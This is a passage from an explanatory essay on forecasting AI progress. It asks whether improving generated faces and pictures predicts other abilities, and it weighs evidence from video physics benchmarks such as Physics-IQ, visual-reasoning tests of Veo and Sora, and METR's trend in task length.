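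Video had no comparable series of scores to extend, so the forecaster would have needed an analogy with still images. In 2024, about three years after DALL·E, diffusion models could make pictures that seemed indistinguishable from photographs. Meta presented Make-A-Video, an early text-to-video generator, in September 2022. If video followed the same schedule, then by about the end of 2025 people could only guess whether the best short clips were real.

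*Video Reality Test* counts against that forecast, since its experts were right about four times in five. The forecast may have missed by less than this suggests, because the schedule for pictures was based on what the best pictures could pass for, while the video test used expert judges. Still, a video gives viewers far more to check than a picture does. Every frame has to look real, and objects have to keep their shape and move plausibly from one frame to the next. Since Google's Veo 3 began generating matching sound in 2025, viewers have also been able to check whether a knife makes the right noise as it cuts.

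## Judging what the trend says about other AI abilities

Some people read the improvement in generated pictures as a sign of how fast AI in general is advancing. The economist Max Roser makes a careful version of this argument in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022). He shows nine generated images, one for each year from 2014 to 2022. The first six come from papers on GANs, up to StyleGAN2, and the last three come from an early diffusion model (2020), DALL·E (2021) and Imagen (2022). The final image shows a Pomeranian wearing a crown on a throne, with two tiger soldiers beside it.

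Roser presents the pictures alongside other evidence. One chart covers tests from handwriting recognition to language understanding, scaled so that AI's first score is −100 and the human score is 0. AI passes the human score in every area. He also shows PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, explaining six jokes. Another chart shows the computing used to train AI systems, which doubled about every 20 months for six decades and about every six months from 2010.

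The pictures are therefore only part of his evidence. The main forecast he cites, a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2040, comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and is based on trends in computing. He also warns that progress in a field can seem faster if researchers start comparing AI with people late, and that AI systems can beat people on tests but fail in surprising ways elsewhere. Still, he concludes there are "no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon".

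### Shared causes

The best reason to generalise from progress in image generation is that it shares causes with progress in other areas of AI. DALL·E, VALL-E and Stable Diffusion 3 all used transformers, as language models do. Developers of all these systems buy similar chips and compete for the same investment, and in both language and images the training loss falls predictably as training uses more computing power. Cheaper chips or a better network design that helps one field will probably help the others.

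Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, expect video models to become general tools for vision. They reason that language models became general tools through large-scale training to continue text from the web, and that video generators learn in the same way from video.

Pictures also let people without technical training see a change that they would miss in a table of numbers. Most readers cannot interpret a fall in training loss from 0.68 to 0.64, but they can compare a grey smudge with a portrait.

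The argument from shared causes is much weaker for the faces than for the later pictures. On the estimate given earlier, training StyleGAN (2018) took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Our World in Data puts PaLM's training at about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or about 125,000 times as many. Generated faces became convincing without the huge amounts of computation and web-sized datasets later used to train language models. A forecaster who relies on shared causes should therefore give most weight to the pictures from 2021 onwards, which cover only a few years.

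### Looking right and being right

A portrait generator succeeds if it produces any convincing face, but a working program or a route through a maze must meet exact conditions. An error can also do less damage to a picture than to a calculation. Suppose a generator gets each of 20 details right 95% of the time. Its average picture has one mistake, which a viewer may not notice at a glance. A calculation with 20 steps, each equally accurate and dependent on the one before, would come out right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

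Faces also became famous because they improved quickly, and a success picked for that reason may add little evidence about AI progress in general. To use invented numbers, if progress is generally slow and each of 20 fields has an independent 10% chance of five spectacular years, the chance that at least one field has them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and people will share the pictures from that field. If progress is generally fast, the chance is close to 100%. Someone who began by thinking fast and slow progress equally likely should therefore raise the probability of fast progress only from 50% to about 53% after seeing one spectacular row of pictures. The pictures would be stronger evidence if progress in different fields had shared causes, because success in one field would then be more closely linked to success in the rest.

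### Physics in generated video

Video generators offer a direct test of whether realism brings other abilities with it, because researchers can measure how real a video looks separately from whether its events could happen. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark for this purpose in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 small experiments, each twice from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes.

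A generator receives a description and either a single frame or up to three seconds of video, then has to produce the next five seconds. A program compares them with the real footage on four measures:

- where movement occurs
- where and when it occurs
- where and how much of it occurs
- how closely the pixels match

For the first three, it divides the overlap between the real and generated movement by the total that either covers. Because real takes of the same experiment vary, the researchers scaled the combined score so that a second real take gets 100.

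In the realism test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, was given a real clip and a generated one and had to pick the fake. A lower figure means more realistic video. The table gives four of the eight results.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Fakes that Gemini identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
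| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones but had the lowest physics score of the eight models. Runway Gen 3 had to continue a video in which a burning match is lowered into water. Every frame looked good, but the sequence was impossible because a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

Motamed and colleagues conclude that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism", but eight generators are too few to establish that. They found a correlation of −0.46, with a 95% interval from about −0.88 to 0.36. The result does show that a generator can produce more realistic video than another and still do worse on physics. This finding also needs qualifying, because Sora often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the measures count such a cut as wrong movement.

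A later audit confirmed how much camera behaviour affects scores. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) ran the original prompts on Sora 2 and got a score of 42.8 in October 2025 but only 12.7 in April 2026, under the same product name. Clearer prompts, which described a fixed camera in more detail, raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A forecaster who had only the two scores from the original prompts might have concluded that Sora 2 had lost most of its ability to simulate physics in six months.

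The audit also found that about a third of the prompts were unclear and that nearly 30% of the reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these faults and changing how the scores are combined, Rädsch and colleagues tested six generators, which scored between 25 and 35. The highest score anyone had reported on the original benchmark was 62.6, more than double the best result of January 2025. Video generators have evidently improved at this test, but the corrected scores can't be compared with the original ones to measure how fast.

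### Measuring the laws themselves

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid the need for matching footage by checking physical laws directly. A ball thrown at 45° with speed $v$ under gravity $g$ reaches a height $H$ and lands at a distance $R$, where

$$H = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The ratio doesn't depend on speed or the strength of gravity, so a program can measure it in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene. The benchmark has 40 such tasks, including pendulums, reflections, melting ice and magnets.

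An AI model first rates each video's consistency, based on whether the objects persist and the scene stays continuous. Consistency makes up 15% of the total score and physics 85%, but physics counts only if the consistency rating is at least 80 out of 100.

In October 2026, the best of eight generators, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. The free-fall task shows most clearly that a video can look smooth while its motion is wrong, as when a falling ball looks right in every frame but speeds up at the wrong rate. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average total score was 26.61. Consistency supplied 12 to 15 of those points, so the physics part must have averaged about 14 to 17 on its own 100-point scale.

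All eight generators scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels, but all scored zero for physics when a block of ice had to melt with a stone inside it. Gao and colleagues suggest that generators do better when the answer is a stable arrangement than when one event has to follow from another. A still portrait is the extreme case of a stable arrangement, which is another reason to expect faces to be a poor guide to harder tasks.

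Their program is reliable on simple material, and it gave computer-drawn animations that obeyed the laws an average physics score of 97.5. On generated videos, it ranked pairs in the same order as a human rater 52% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 57% of the time. The low agreement among people suggests that they are poor judges of physics too, or at least that many of the videos were hard to rank. Small differences between generators on this benchmark therefore mean little, but the failure on free fall is too large to be explained by unreliable scoring.

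### Solving puzzles without training

Wiedemer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, present the most optimistic evidence. They gave Google's own Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, and found that it could do many visual tasks it hadn't been trained for, such as outlining objects and completing symmetrical patterns. In a maze test, a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of small 5 × 5 mazes within ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced only five months earlier.

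Allowing ten tries makes the result look more dependable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 14% chance of success on each try would be enough to solve 78% of them in ten tries, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. That is still far better than Veo 2's chance per try, which would be about 1.5% on the same assumption. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound, because a different picture or wording might produce better results. On one symmetry test, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points.

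In a set of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to work out how one object had changed and apply the same change to another. It could handle changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing.

Some of the successes may come from a separate language model, which Google's service uses to rewrite each prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve those from the picture alone.

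Later tests checked the steps as well as the answer. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports that Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 scored 66% and 70% on reasoning tasks when judges looked only at the final frame. Both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be valid, since a circle can end up in the right place even if it jumps through a wall to get there. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) calls this pattern an "Illusion of Reasoning". It gives Sora 2 Pro's videos 85.5% for visual quality, though their logic often fails closer checks.

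*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined both requirements. Its 27 kinds of task use realistic pictures, and an AI judge multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules. A video in which nothing happens breaks no rules but scores badly because it makes no progress toward the goal. Seedance 2.0 led with 51.0, ahead of Sora 2 at 36.7 and Veo 3.1 at 32.0.

He and colleagues tried two easy examples of each task on several leading generators, and kept the task only if at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good at ranking current generators. But it also removes tasks that all or none of them can do, so we can't read the 51.0 as "halfway to human reasoning".

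A task's difficulty matters as much as its type. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) describes a sliding-block puzzle with several levels. Veo 3.1 solves the easiest level without trouble but can't solve the two hardest, largely because it loses track of objects in crowded scenes.

Researchers also disagree about how video generators solve problems. Wiedemer and colleagues compared the sequence of frames to the written steps a language model uses to work through a problem. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this, citing experiments that disturbed the process, and places the reasoning mainly in the denoising steps, which work on the whole video at once. A study by He and colleagues found that later denoising steps mostly polish an early guess and seldom correct it. If that is right, a longer video doesn't give the generator more steps for working through a problem,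 and the analogy between video generators and language models is weaker than their shared training recipe suggests.

### How the dates compare

By December 2019, StyleGAN2 was generating faces that people could tell from real ones no better than by guessing. Language models were at a much earlier stage. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was still well behind models trained for a single task on many of those tasks. As late as December 2022, Our World in Data wrote that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts".

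Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had even more room to improve. In METR's trend, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled ten times from December 2019 to November 2025, an increase of about a thousandfold. Over the same six years, detection tests on portraits had almost no room left to show improvement.

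The table lists three conclusions that someone could have drawn from the row of faces at the end of 2019.

| Conclusion from the faces | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has levelled off, so AI is near a plateau | Little change in other abilities | Software tasks grew about a thousandfold in length by November 2025 |
| Other abilities are improving at the same pace | Language catches up with faces soon | Long, coherent text was still out of reach in December 2022, on Roser's account |
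| Realism brings understanding | Realistic video obeys physics | The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100 in October 2026 |

The generated faces would have been useful evidence to someone who doubted that neural networks could improve quickly at anything, but they would not have helped anyone choose between these conclusions or predict when any of them would come true.

Current scores for understanding are also uneven, even within one model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 test of how well AI models judge videos, in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics. A model that recognises what is in a scene may still misjudge what should happen next.

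### What direct measures add

Forecasts of how long a task AI agents will be able to complete should start from measured task lengths. Task lengths have a scale and no obvious ceiling, so they allow a holdout test, which the row of faces does not. Measuring the ability directly also makes disagreements specific. METR's exponential and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the same models predict different task lengths for a given month, so later results can count against one of them.

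Direct measures also have faults. Physics-IQ had unclear prompts, and VGI-Bench used pre-selected tasks. Researchers could find these faults because the tests had written rules and published results. They corrected the Physics-IQ prompts and ran the generators again, which nobody can do with a row of pictures whose selection rule is unknown.

When an ability has no good benchmark, a forecaster may need a substitute, which should require the same kind of correctness as the ability itself. For a robot that plans its movements with generated video, the free-fall and collision tests are a much better substitute than portraits, and tests that check every step are better than those that check only the last frame.

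The forecaster should also check that the substitute has tracked the target in the past, preferably by testing whether years with unusually large gains on one also had unusually large gains on the other. It isn't enough that both scores rose, because any two measures that rose between 2014 and 2022 will be strongly correlated, even unrelated ones such as the quality of generated faces and house prices. The forecaster could instead compare many generators at a single date, but most studies include too few. With eight generators, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with twenty, the threshold is about 0.44.
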